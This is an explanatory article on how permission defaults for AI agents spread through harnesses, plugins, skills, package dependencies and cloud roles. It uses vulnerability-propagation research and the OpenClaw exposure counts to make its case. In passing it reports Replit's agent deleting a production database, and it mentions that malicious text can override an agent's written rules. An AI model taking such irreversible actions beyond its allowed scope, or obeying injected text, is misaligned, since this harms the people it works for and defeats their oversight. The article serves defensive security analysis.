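# How agent permission defaults spread through plugin and package ecosystems

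## Agent permissions, defaults and software supply chains

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It reads files, runs commands or calls other services, then uses the results to continue. Developers can build one on an *agent framework*, a software library for making agents. The framework's *permission default* determines what the agent may do, and whether it must ask a person first, unless someone changes the setting. The maintainers' choice of default therefore applies in every *deployment* (one running installation of an agent, with its own settings and credentials) where nobody has changed it. The number of such deployments, and how soon a new default would reach them, depend on how the software is distributed.

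### From a request to a running command

A language model only produces text. The program that turns that text into action is called a *harness*. It runs the model as an agent, gives it tools and enforces permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out thirty decisions in building a harness, some of which arise only in harnesses with a particular feature, such as a sandbox. It treats the model as untrusted throughout, describing the model's reply as "a request, not a decision".

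Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The model edits a file, then calls the shell tool with the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. Before running the command, the harness compares it with its saved rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the harness shows the command to the developer, who can approve it once, refuse it, or approve it and tell the harness not to ask again about `npm test`. The last option creates an *allow rule*, a saved setting that lets the agent run a class of commands without asking. Claude Code writes the rule to a file in the project's repository and applies it in every later session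 there.

After approval, the harness runs the command under the developer's own user account. The command `npm test`, for example, runs whatever script the project's files define under that name, along with all the code that the script loads. Permission rules match the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that rules about files do not restrict a script that opens files itself. A sandbox does, because the operating system limits which files and network addresses the process can reach. OpenAI's guide to Codex, *Agent approvals & security*, similarly separates the sandbox mode, which sets what commands can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when Codex must stop and ask. Outside a sandbox, Joshi points out, a process can read any file that the user can. On a programmer's machine, those files may include cloud logins and the tokens for publishing packages.

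When a developer builds an application for others, there may be nobody at a terminal to answer permission requests. The Claude Agent SDK, a framework for running Claude Code inside other programs, lets the developer supply a function that answers in the person's place. Anthropic places this function last of six steps, after custom scripts called hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and allow rules. If an earlier step approves a call, the function doesn't run, so a permissive mode set elsewhere can bypass most of the developer's checks.

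Add-ons widen what an agent can do, and some carry permissions of their own. A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain that installing a skill means copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills, after which the skill can use the shell, files, network access and credentials that the session already has. A skill's author may also list tools that the skill pre-approves. In at least one major agent, this list removes the prompts for those tools but leaves every other tool available. The researchers scanned 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces, and 770 of the 6,061 with a readable header pre-approved at least one tool. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and Claude Code applies its deny, ask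 and allow rules to MCP tools as well. A *plugin* bundles add-ons and configuration so that a user or a team can install them as one unit.

### Packages, version ranges and lockfiles

Maintainers usually distribute a framework as a package. They publish each release to a public catalogue called a *registry*, and developers download it with a program called a package manager. For JavaScript, the main registry and the usual package manager are both called npm.

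Suppose a project called `ticket-bot` sorts customer e-mails. Its developer lists one required package, `mail-agent`, which in turn requires a framework, `agent-core`. For `ticket-bot`, `mail-agent` is a *direct dependency* and `agent-core` is a *transitive dependency*, one that is included because another package requires it. The framework's *dependency depth*, the number of steps between it and the project, is two. Everything that builds on `agent-core`, at any depth, is *downstream* of it. The developer of `ticket-bot` may never have heard of the framework or its permission default.

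In a hypothetical example, `agent-core` has four releases: 1.0.0, 1.1.0, 1.2.0 and 2.0.0. Agents run shell commands without asking in the first two releases, but must ask from 1.2.0 on. The numbers follow semantic versioning, in which the first number rises with incompatible changes, the second with compatible new features and the third with compatible bug fixes. `mail-agent` can specify a *version range* for `agent-core` instead of one exact release, and npm normally selects the highest release in that range.

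| What `mail-agent` specifies | Releases allowed | Fresh install gets | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1.1.0` | 1.1.0 only | 1.1.0 | run without asking |
| `~1.1.0` | from 1.1.0, below 1.2.0 | 1.1.0 | run without asking |
| `^1.1.0` | from 1.1.0, below 2.0.0 | 1.2.0 | wait for approval |

Fixing a dependency to one exact version, as in the first row, is called *pinning*. It protects against surprises, but the tutorial *Read version ranges* warns that it also misses patches. When a developer adds a package, npm writes the caret form shown in the last row, according to npm's introduction to its version calculator. In this example, the caret range lets the stricter default through only because the maintainers numbered the change 1.2.0. They could have argued that the change was incompatible, because a new prompt breaks programs that run unattended, and numbered it 2.0.0. The caret range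 would then have excluded it.

The range determines which version a fresh install gets, but later installs usually follow a *lockfile*. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, this file describes the exact tree of packages that npm installed, so that later installs produce an identical tree even if newer releases exist. If the developer of `ticket-bot` first installed it when 1.1.0 was the newest release, every colleague and server that installs from the lockfile gets 1.1.0 until somebody updates it. npm uses the lockfile in `ticket-bot` and, since version 12, ignores any lockfile that the publisher of `mail-agent` ships inside the package.

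Even without a lockfile, npm may not install the newest version that a range allows. Suppose `ticket-bot` has a second dependency that accepts only `~1.1.0` of the framework. If npm has already installed 1.1.0 for that dependency, it reuses the copy for `mail-agent`, because 1.1.0 also satisfies `^1.1.0`. Resolving each range separately would have predicted 1.2.0. *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case and presents a program that applies npm's actual rules. In over 90 percent of cases, the program's result exactly matched a real installation.

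Pandey and colleagues found declared dependencies in 2,871 skill listings, and 99 percent of those listings left at least one dependency without a fixed version. Such a dependency can change without any action by the skill's author.

### Three routes for a default

The framework in `ticket-bot` illustrates the first route, inherited code. The framework contains the default value, nobody downstream writes it down, and it changes when the installed version changes. Similarly, the installed release of the Claude Agent SDK determines the permission mode when neither the developer nor a settings file sets one. Anthropic changed the resulting mode for some of these applications in version 2.1.302.

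An intermediate layer can interrupt this inheritance. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that hosts several coding agents and configures all of them with its own approval policy in place of their makers' defaults. Users must always approve the submission of a workflow, even if they have turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. An *override* is an explicit value of this kind, set by an intermediate package or by the operator of a deployment.

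Permission settings also spread through copied files. Teams check them into version control, developers start from published templates, and users copy skill folders. Anthropic supports checking settings into version control and offers starter configurations as templates. An ordinary copy keeps no link to its original, so later corrections to the original do not reach it. Changes to the harness's built-in default do not affect it either, because the harness treats the copied value as an explicit setting, even though the person who copied the file may never have read it. As a safeguard, Claude Code applies the allow rules in a project's shared settings file only after the user has accepted a dialog that lists them. Rules that restrict the agent do not require this consent.

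The third route is central control, where the setting comes from a server. Claude Code fetches server-managed settings when it starts and, Anthropic says, refreshes them every hour. These settings take precedence over user and project settings. OpenAI similarly delivers requirements for Codex from the cloud, and these take precedence over requirements stored on the device. In both products, the customer's administrators write the policy and the vendor delivers it. Anthropic can also use its servers to turn off auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. New sessions that would have started in auto mode then start in Manual. Central control is by far the fastest route, though Anthropic cautions that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a new policy. The maintainers of `agent-core` have no way to deliver settings from a server, so they can only publish a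 new release and wait for others to adopt it.

### Vulnerabilities as the nearest measured case

A registry records which packages depend on a framework but not which permission mode a deployment runs in, so nobody can tell from the registry alone how far a default has spread. Security researchers have made good progress on a similar problem with vulnerabilities. Like an inherited default, a vulnerability belongs to particular releases, spreads with them through layers of software whose authors may not know of it, and stays until a different release replaces them. For vulnerabilities, researchers also have a public list of affected releases, which they can join to the registry's records.

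Liu and colleagues traced known vulnerabilities through dependencies across the whole of npm as it stood at the end of 2020, with about 1.15 million packages, 10.9 million releases and 62 million direct dependency relations. The 815 known vulnerabilities in their data were in just 624 packages, yet 20 percent of all packages had at least one release with a vulnerable package among its dependencies. A few packages can therefore affect a large part of an ecosystem, which is the main reason to expect that a permission default in a popular framework can too.

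The study also tracked the vulnerabilities over time and found that in 87 percent of cases the fixed version was released before the vulnerability became public, so most of the remaining delay was downstream. About 90 percent of the vulnerable dependencies could eventually be removed, after a year on average, but 40 percent of the vulnerabilities never disappeared completely. These figures count every package equally, whether nobody runs it or it runs on thousands of servers. They are therefore better evidence of how a default would spread through packages than of how many machines it would reach.

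A default also differs from a vulnerability in ways that affect the numbers, first because it is intentional. Once a vulnerability is known, hardly anyone defends it, and the repaired release is clearly better. A permission default has no repaired release until its maintainers decide they want a different value, and they may make it stricter or looser. Anthropic, for example, changed the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions from asking a person to automated review.

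A default that works as designed doesn't normally trigger a security alert either. Vulnerability scanners look for listed flaws, and reviewers of add-ons mostly look for malice. Pandey and colleagues found 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, a score for how much a skill gives an agent access to. Of these, 1,306 showed no sign of harmful intent, so a review for malice alone would pass them. The study also shows that a scanner can profile what a skill is able to do, but people have chosen to scan for other things. Until they scan for this too, users get no warning to update, and a changed default may well spread more slowly than a security patch released through the same packages.

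An operator can override a permission default with one line in a settings file and keep the same version, whereas vulnerable code generally stays vulnerable until someone patches or replaces it. The number of deployments that contain a framework is therefore an upper limit on the number that run under its default. Overrides also persist when the default changes, so a user who explicitly chose a permissive mode will generally keep it after the maintainers adopt a stricter one.

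Finally, some users want the permissive setting because frequent prompts are tiresome, whereas nobody keeps a vulnerability for its convenience. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that these products often force users to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions with little transparency. Joshi suspects, from a single observation, that harmless approval requests push people towards the most permissive mode. A deployment that still runs under a permissive default may belong to someone who never looked at the setting or someone who looked and was content, and the two would respond differently to a change.

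Estimating the effect of a permission default across an ecosystem requires four quantities. The first is the number of deployments that run on the framework, and the second is the share of them in which the intermediate layers leave the default unchanged. The third is the *retention rate*, the share of deployments receiving the default that keep it. The fourth is the *update lag*, the time from the release of a changed value until it runs in a given deployment.

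## Finding out what the default is and who sets it

Before estimating how far a permission default has spread, an investigator has to establish what the default is, which can be surprisingly hard. The investigator needs to record the software version, the layer that sets the value, and what the software does when the setting is absent. Defaults can differ between releases of the same product. The layer determines who can change the value and how the change would reach a deployment.

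### Versions, layers and absent settings

A deployment usually has defaults at several layers. Training gives the model default behaviors, such as how readily it asks before deleting a file, but the model cannot enforce them. The framework or harness has its own permission default, and plugins and skills can add settings. In the cloud, a role lists the resources the agent's program may use. If the program accepts connections, its network binding determines which other machines can reach it.

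*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products as of April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. It finds that a typical product combines two or three layers of enforcement. Claude Code, for example, combines a list of blocked commands in the harness with a sandbox in the operating system, and Google's Agent Development Kit combines an isolated runtime with cloud permissions. Each layer has its own default, and a strict default at one layer does not restrict an action that passes only through another.

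When a setting is absent, the program's code determines its value, which may depend on where the program is running. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, has two defaults for `gateway.bind` in the same release. This setting determines where the gateway, the server through which people and other programs control OpenClaw, accepts connections. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure* page, if an operator omits the setting on an ordinary machine, the gateway accepts connections only from that machine. If the operator omits it in a container, an isolated environment for running packaged software, the gateway detects the container and listens on all of the container's network interfaces.

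A missing value can also become one that nobody intended. According to OpenClaw's *Changelog*, version 2026.1.30 fixed a bug that could turn a missing access token into the literal text "undefined". The current gateway refuses to start if the token is that text, blank, or a placeholder from the published examples.

The surest way to find out a default is to install the relevant release on a clean machine, configure nothing and observe what it does. The source code is the next best evidence, because it contains the value the program falls back on. Documentation usually describes the newest release, which may not be the one people run.

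### Open, closed, partial and tiered defaults

Wang and colleagues sort products by what they do before the user has configured anything. An *open* default allows every action until the user restricts some. A *closed* default denies every action until the user permits some. A *partial* default lets common actions run and holds back dangerous ones, and a *tiered* default differs from layer to layer.

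The table gives their findings for eight products in April 2026. Aider, Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI are harnesses for programming, like Claude Code and Codex. Amazon Bedrock is a cloud platform for AI models and agents.

| Product | Default in April 2026 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | No sandbox | Open |
| Claude Code | Asks before sensitive actions (since changed) | Partial |
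| Cursor | Edits files automatically, asks before shell commands | Partial |
| Codex | Can write in the project folder, with the network off | Closed |
| Gemini CLI | Restricted mode, which asks before every action | Closed |
| Copilot CLI | The user must trust each directory first | Closed |
| OpenClaw | Denies tools to the agent, allows them inside the sandbox | Tiered |
| Amazon Bedrock | Inherits the account's permissions; guardrails apply only once attached | Tiered |

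The Claude Code entry predates Anthropic's switch to automated review. That switch does not fit the four classes well, because the classes describe which actions the harness holds back, and the switch changed who decides about those actions. Other vendors may also have changed their defaults since April, so anyone using a row should check it against the vendor's documentation for the installed version.

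Wang and colleagues also give Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode and Cursor's Auto-Run as examples of open defaults. Both skip all approvals, but the table omits them because users have to switch them on, which makes them overrides. The label for Codex is also debatable. Codex automatically approves operations inside its sandbox and asks only when an operation would cross the boundary. With no configuration, it can therefore edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, which is hard to reconcile with a default that denies everything. "Partial" would fit at least as well. The classes are convenient for comparing products, but an estimate should use the actual default setting.

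Frameworks are harder to classify because the developer who builds on one often sets the default. LangChain, for example, provides an interrupt at which a person can approve, edit or reject a tool call. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets developers have the agent consult a person when its confidence is low. To find out whether a deployment uses such a feature, an investigator has to read the application's code as well as the framework's.

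Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident in their survey to open defaults. In one, Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025, which they trace to a sandbox configuration that allowed writing to production systems during development. These findings do not establish how much riskier an open default is, since that would require the number of deployments in each class. The coding also leaves some room for error because two researchers independently coded only a fifth of the material. One of them coded the rest, and the other spot-checked it.

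### Written rules and enforced settings

Some apparent permission settings are only text instructions to the model. Claude Code reads project instructions from a file named `CLAUDE.md` and passes them to the model. If a developer writes "never run npm publish" there, the model has to interpret the instruction and may not follow it. A deny rule for the same command would stop the harness from running it even if the model tried to. Cursor's rules files and the planning instructions for Devin, another programming agent, also work only if the model follows them.

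*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often a written security rule has an enforceable equivalent. Yan collected `CLAUDE.md` files from 481 public repositories in August 2026 and extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and assessed whether Claude Code's documented controls could enforce each rule in full without extra code. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 lines and sentences without seeing the model's answers or each other's.

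Only about 4 to 16 percent of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. The strictest standard gave an estimate of 4.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.7. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match because a deny rule can block that exact command. There is no match for "Never commit secrets or tokens" because the built-in controls can recognise commands and file paths but cannot check whether a commit contains a secret. A developer could add a scanner for this, but it would not count as a built-in control.

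The files came from a search that ranks results by relevance and returns at most 1,000, so they are not a random sample of projects. The extraction method found only about two thirds of the eligible rules in files that an annotator read in full. The study measured whether a matching control existed, not whether the developer had switched it on, so the share of written rules that a built-in control enforces is probably lower than the share with a match.

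Written rules can still change what an agent does. Yan cites earlier evidence that removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1 percent. Wang and colleagues, however, compare such rules to asking the agent to promise to behave, because malicious text that misleads the model can also override its instructions. Both views can be right, since a written rule can make an action rarer without making it impossible. A record of defaults should therefore list instruction files separately from enforced settings. If a project template tells the agent to ask before deploying but includes no ask rule, the harness's default still applies.

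### The role that AWS's starter toolkit created

An agent in the cloud also has the permissions of its role, which a review of the harness would not reveal. Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides a starter toolkit for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for hosting agents. The toolkit's `agentcore launch` command sets up a runtime, a memory store, a place for the agent's container image and a role. The toolkit can generate the role, so the developer need not write one.

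Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the generated role and found wildcards that matched every resource of a given kind in the AWS account, where the role could have named only the agent's own. The agent could read the stored memory of any other agent whose memory identifier it had. It could also start any other agent and download any container image in the account's registry, including images for unrelated work. It could run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which have their own roles, and so use permissions that its own role lacked. The wildcards covered only AgentCore and the container registry, so the role did not give the agent control of everything in the account.

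Unit 42 reported this to AWS on November 17, 2025, and received clarifications on January 28, 2026. AWS replied that the generated roles do not follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs, and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to the documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 does not report that AWS narrowed the role's permissions. The warning helps developers who read that page, but the toolkit appeals to developers because a single command handles the setup, and some will use whatever it creates in production.

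This default also persists differently from one in a framework's code, because once the toolkit has created a role, the role exists in the customer's account independently of the toolkit, much like a copied configuration file. A newer toolkit version is therefore not evidence that the role's permissions are narrower. Someone with access to the account has to read the role to find out whether a deployment still has the broad permissions.

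### OpenClaw's disputed network default

In early 2026, security companies found tens of thousands of OpenClaw gateways that anyone on the internet could reach, and writers disagreed about whether the default setting was the cause. The news site Techzine, citing the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, reported that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces by default, and the security company Bitdefender said the same. But *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that the program listens only on the local machine by default and that some operators had chosen to expose it. AI Insight Log, in *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, also blamed users who had changed the setting.

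The answer determines who could have fixed the problem. If the default caused it, the maintainers could have closed many of these gateways by changing the default and persuading people to update. A new default would have made no difference if operators had set the value themselves.

For an ordinary installation, the code supports Censys. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* quotes the line that chose the address in version 2026.2.6-3. The program used the command-line value if there was one, then the configuration file's value, and otherwise `loopback`, which accepts connections only from the same machine. It also refused to start on a wider address without a token or password. The analysis defends the project, but it cites specific lines of code that anyone can check. The maintainers' changelog lists no change to the network default in the releases from 2026.1.31 to 2026.2.6,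 so the local default was probably in place by the end of January.

The claim about all interfaces is true of the project's setup for Docker, a tool for running containers. Its configuration for Docker Compose, which starts containers from a prepared file, set the address to `lan`, meaning all interfaces. This let a browser on the host machine reach the gateway, which it could not do if the gateway listened only on `loopback`, because inside a container `loopback` refers to the container itself. According to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* page, the Docker setup script still uses `lan`.

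The default for a container without the script has changed. In an earlier documentation update, *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, the maintainers gave `loopback` as the default and told Docker users to override it and set credentials. The gateway now makes that adjustment itself.

| Installation, with no setting from the operator | Earlier default | Current default | What sets it |
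|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on a machine | Same machine only | Same machine only | The gateway's code |
| In a container, without the setup script | Same container only | All interfaces | The gateway's code, after it detects the container |
| With the project's Docker setup | All interfaces | All interfaces | Files supplied with the project |

A gateway that listens on all interfaces is reachable from the public internet only if the ports the operator publishes, the firewall and the network around the machine also allow it.

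*Known Vulnerabilities*, a page on the unofficial site ClawDocs, offers another explanation, which is that the gateway's "old default" was to listen on all interfaces and the maintainers later changed it. The page doesn't name the release that made the change, and its example uses a setting called `gateway.host`, whereas the official name is `gateway.bind`. The page is weak evidence, but it may be right about the earliest releases. About 78 percent of the gateways that SecurityScorecard found still carried one of the project's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and the analysis of its report concedes that those versions may have been more permissive.

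Many gateways were also public for reasons unrelated to the network binding. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) found 49 percent of exposed gateways on the standard web ports, 80 and 443, which suggests that many sit behind a reverse proxy, a server that forwards outside requests. A proxy can make a gateway on the same machine publicly reachable even if the gateway listens only locally. In a sample of 2,500 addresses, 98.6 percent belonged to cloud or hosting providers, so most of these were probably deliberate server installations. None of these scans separates Docker installations from the rest, so the share of gateways exposed because of a default is unknown.

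### Why the scans gave such different numbers

The largest published count of exposed OpenClaw gateways is 28 times Censys' first count. Part of the difference is real growth. Censys found 21,639 on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 under a week earlier. It searched for page titles containing "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed pages that already used the new name, OpenClaw.

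SecurityScorecard first searched by page title and found 24,034 instances, according to Techzine. After also searching for the project's icons, certificates and related domain names, it reported 40,214 instances in early February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* adds that these were spread over 28,663 internet addresses, an average of 1.4 per address, so the number of instances is not the number of machines. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes the continuing rise to adoption. ClawDocs reports that follow-up scans with expanded detection had found more than 135,000 instances by February 9. That increase therefore includes both new installations and existing ones that earlier scans had missed.

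The search method can halve a count even within one database. On February 3, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* reported 17,590 instances from a search by page title but 8,260 from a search by technical fingerprint on the usual ports. Of the instances, 47 percent used the default port, 18789, so a search limited to the usual ports missed about half.

CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, found 63,070 live OpenClaw instances in Censys' data on March 31 and inferred a fall of about 53 percent from SecurityScorecard's 135,000. But the March query covered only four ports, and nearly all of its results were on port 18789. If 47 percent of instances still used that port, the total across all ports would have been about 133,000, almost no decline. This check is rough because the 47 percent comes from a different scanner two months earlier, but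 it shows that the two counts cannot establish a fall.

The 605,904 figure comes from fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, which describes a public list of exposed instances and also promotes a commercial service for deploying agents. AI Insight Log gave 250,586 for what appears to be the same list at another time. Each record on the list includes an activity status, which suggests entries may remain after a gateway goes offline. If so, the total is cumulative and is not comparable to a count of gateways that answered a scan within the past day or two. Wider scanning could also explain part of the difference.

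These figures do not measure the total number of OpenClaw deployments. An internet scan cannot detect a gateway that keeps the local default and has no proxy in front of it, so the scans miss the deployments that the default kept off the public internet. Detecting a gateway also does not show what its agent may do. Most of the gateways that Censys found still required a token, and a separate setting controls whether the agent must ask before running a command.

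## Tracing a default through layers of dependencies

An investigator can use the package registry, instead of an internet scan, to list the packages that depend on the framework, then the packages that depend on those, and so on. Liu and colleagues traced vulnerabilities this way across all of npm. The same method would work for a permission default if the investigator marked the releases that contain it instead of the vulnerable ones.

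### From registry records to an installed tree

The study's graph has nodes for packages, individual releases and vulnerabilities. Links connect each package to its releases, in order. Other links run from each release to the packages it depends on, and record the version range it accepts and the newest release in that range. Each vulnerability links to the releases that contain it. Packages and releases need separate nodes because the 815 vulnerabilities affected only 14,651 of the 10.9 million releases. For the hypothetical framework `agent-core`, an investigator would mark only the two releases with the permissive default, 1.0.0 and 1.1.0.

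As with `ticket-bot`, what a release accepts can differ from what npm installs, so the researchers' program imitates an installation:

1. Place the chosen release in an empty folder and add it to a queue.
2. Take the next release from the queue and go through its dependencies in alphabetical order.
3. If a suitable release of a dependency is already installed where this one can find it, reuse that copy.
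4. Otherwise, pick the newest release in the range, install it as near the top of the folder tree as possible, and add it to the queue.
5. When the queue is empty, use the record of which release relies on which to draw the tree.

The program also follows some of npm's smaller rules, such as its preference for releases that are not deprecated. It can reconstruct what npm would have installed on a given date by ignoring everything released after that date. An investigator could use this to find which packages would have received `agent-core` 1.1.0 in a particular month.

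To check the program, Liu and colleagues selected 103,609 releases of popular or highly connected packages, of which they could install 82,415. The predicted tree matched the real one exactly in 90.58 percent of the cases that the program could calculate. A public tool that resolves each range separately, known as simple reachability, matched in 53.33 percent.

The simpler method did much better at finding which vulnerable packages were in the tree. It found 97.7 percent of them, against 98.1 percent for the simulation. But it found only 78.31 percent of the paths by which those packages reached the top of the tree, against 92.60 percent. These figures don't measure how much each method wrongly added. Simple reachability may be good enough for a first list of packages that contain a framework, but an investigator needs the simulation's paths to find out which packages could have overridden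 the framework's default.

### How far vulnerable code spread

Vulnerable code in 294 npm packages reached 229,037 packages that depended on them, or 20 percent of all npm packages. It affected 24.78 percent of releases. The newest releases of 16.17 percent of packages were still affected, so updating did not remove the problem. One vulnerability in lodash, a widely used collection of utility functions, reached 79,459 packages.

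The average affected release had about four vulnerable packages in its dependency tree and 32.5 paths leading to them, or roughly eight paths per package. Nearly 90 percent of the paths were longer than three steps, but a large tree with many branches contributes many long paths, so this figure doesn't show that most affected packages were far from the vulnerable code. A third of the affected releases had a vulnerable package among their direct dependencies. A framework's default could likewise reach the same application by both a short path and several long ones.

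For 49.57 percent of affected releases, all the multi-step paths entered through a single direct dependency, and for 78.94 percent they entered through at most three. If agent frameworks spread the same way, a developer tracing how a framework got into an application will often need to examine only one direct dependency. An override in that package could also change the default for everything that depends on it.

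*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) uses two measures of dependency. A package's *reach* is the set of packages that depend on it, directly or transitively. Its *implicitly trusted packages* are all the packages it depends on, directly or transitively. In data up to April 2018, installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 packages depending on them, or about 20 to 25 percent of the registry at the time.

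Averaged over the whole registry, reach and implicit trust should be equal, because both count the same pairs of packages, but the paper gives about 230 for reach and 80 for implicit trust. At least one of these figures must come from a different calculation, so neither is safe to use in an estimate.

Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that npm packages have no separate privileges. Each runs with all the permissions of the application that loads it. A package in the tree could therefore change a framework's settings while the program is running, even if it is not on any path between the framework and the application. A map of dependency paths would miss this override.

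The result also depends on which links the investigator counts. Anyone who installs a package gets its regular dependencies, but only people who work on the package get its development dependencies. Zimmermann and colleagues normally left out development dependencies, but included them for `eslint-scope`, part of a code-checking tool, after an attacker published a malicious release of it. They found that it reached more than 100,000 packages. Programmers use a harness such as Claude Code much as they use a code checker, so a count of regular dependencies would largely miss it. Many install a harness as a standalone program, in which case no project lists it as a dependency.

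### From installed code to code that runs

An application can contain a framework without ever running the code that reads its permission default. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, measured a similar gap for vulnerabilities in Maven, the main package ecosystem for Java. Among about 3 million releases from September 2021 to September 2022, they counted those that had a vulnerable package anywhere in their dependency tree. They also identified the functions that each security fix had changed, and checked whether a release's own code could reach one of them through a chain of function calls.

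| What the researchers counted | Direct dependencies only | All dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with a vulnerable package in the tree | 369,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Releases that could call the vulnerable function | about 7,600 | about 14,000 |

Only about 1.2 percent of the releases that contained a vulnerable package could call the vulnerable code. For the ten most widespread vulnerabilities, 786,921 releases contained a vulnerable package and 4,485 could call the vulnerable code. Both counts are sums over the ten vulnerabilities, so a release with two of them appears twice.

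The gap varied widely between vulnerabilities. One in Netty, a networking library, was present in 142,177 releases, of which 90 (about 0.06 percent) could call it. One in dom4j, which processes XML files, was present in 47,820 releases, of which 1,438 (about 3 percent) could call it. The dom4j vulnerability was less widespread but affected far more software in practice. No single correction factor would turn a count of packages into a count of releases that can run the code.

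The method inflates the callable count by treating every non-private function as a possible starting point, including some that no real program uses. It also needs a known fix to locate the vulnerable function, so it probably misses some cases when the researchers could not find a fix.

The 1.2 percent figure should not be applied to permission defaults. A vulnerability may be in a function that hardly any program uses, whereas a harness or framework normally checks its permission setting whenever the agent tries to use a tool. An application will almost certainly read the default if it runs the framework's agent loop, but never if it uses the framework only to format prompts or split documents. I expect the share of dependent applications that read the default to be high for a small framework that only runs agents, and much lower for a broad toolkit.

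An investigator could measure the share directly by repeating the Maven test, replacing the vulnerable function with the function that reads the setting. *AgentFlow* (2026) uses an agent program's source code to build a graph of how its agents, prompts, models, capabilities, memory and control policies are connected, and traces how control and data pass between them. Such a graph could show whether a particular policy applies to a particular tool.

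### The chance that a default survives

Even where the code runs, the framework's default has no effect if another layer passes its own value. Suppose that each layer overrides the default with probability *q*, independently of the others. Each then leaves it alone with probability 1 − *q*, and the default survives all *d* layers with probability

(1 − *q*)^*d*.

Here *d* is the number of packages between the framework and the deployment that could pass a value, including the application's own code. In the `ticket-bot` example, *d* is 2 because both `mail-agent` and `ticket-bot` could set the permission mode. The retention rate already covers later changes by the operator, so including them here would count them twice.

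With *q* = 0.2 and *d* = 4, the default survives with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. It is more likely than not to be lost, even though each layer has an 80% chance of preserving it.

| Chance that one layer overrides | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The calculation has to start at the layer that contains the default, which may not be the lowest one. In MCP, for example, the official software development kits (SDKs) handle communication between an application and a server, but the protocol does not specify whether a person must approve a tool call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. Although 81.1 percent used an official SDK, only 37.2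 percent had a step that blocked a tool call until the user approved it. The SDKs did not supply a common approval default, so each application's developers had to decide for themselves.

The 37.2 percent figure measures how often developers built an approval step. It doesn't estimate *q* or 1 − *q*, because the developers had no inherited value to keep or override. It also doesn't measure how many applications ask by default, because some let the user turn the prompts off and others may ship with them off.

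Other security settings do belong to the SDK. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists a flaw in an SDK whose HTTP transport, the part that exchanges messages over the web, had no protection against DNS rebinding, an attack in which a malicious web page gets a visitor's browser to send requests to a program on the visitor's machine. The recommended fix is to enable protection in the transport layer. A server that uses this transport would inherit the SDK's default unless its developer adds a separate defence, so the count of layers for this setting would begin at the SDK.

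### How many layers agent software has

Researchers have begun to map the dependencies of agent software, but each map covers only part of it. Hu, Nie and colleagues built a graph of 13,486 packages related to language models from npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python (*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, 2025). They started each tree from a package that depends on no other package in the set and followed its dependents downstream. The average tree was only 1.59 layers deep, and 92.57 percent were at most three layers deep.

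These numbers make the ecosystem look shallower than it is for most packages. Half of the trees contained two packages, while the 100 largest contained about 77 percent of all nodes, and the deepest tree had nine layers. When Hu and colleagues traced known vulnerabilities, they found an average of 8 affected packages in the first layer, 142 in the second and 238 in the third, after which the numbers fell. A few very large cases raised these averages, and the medians were 3, 5 and 31. Still, two or three layers seems a more reasonable starting assumption for *d* than one.

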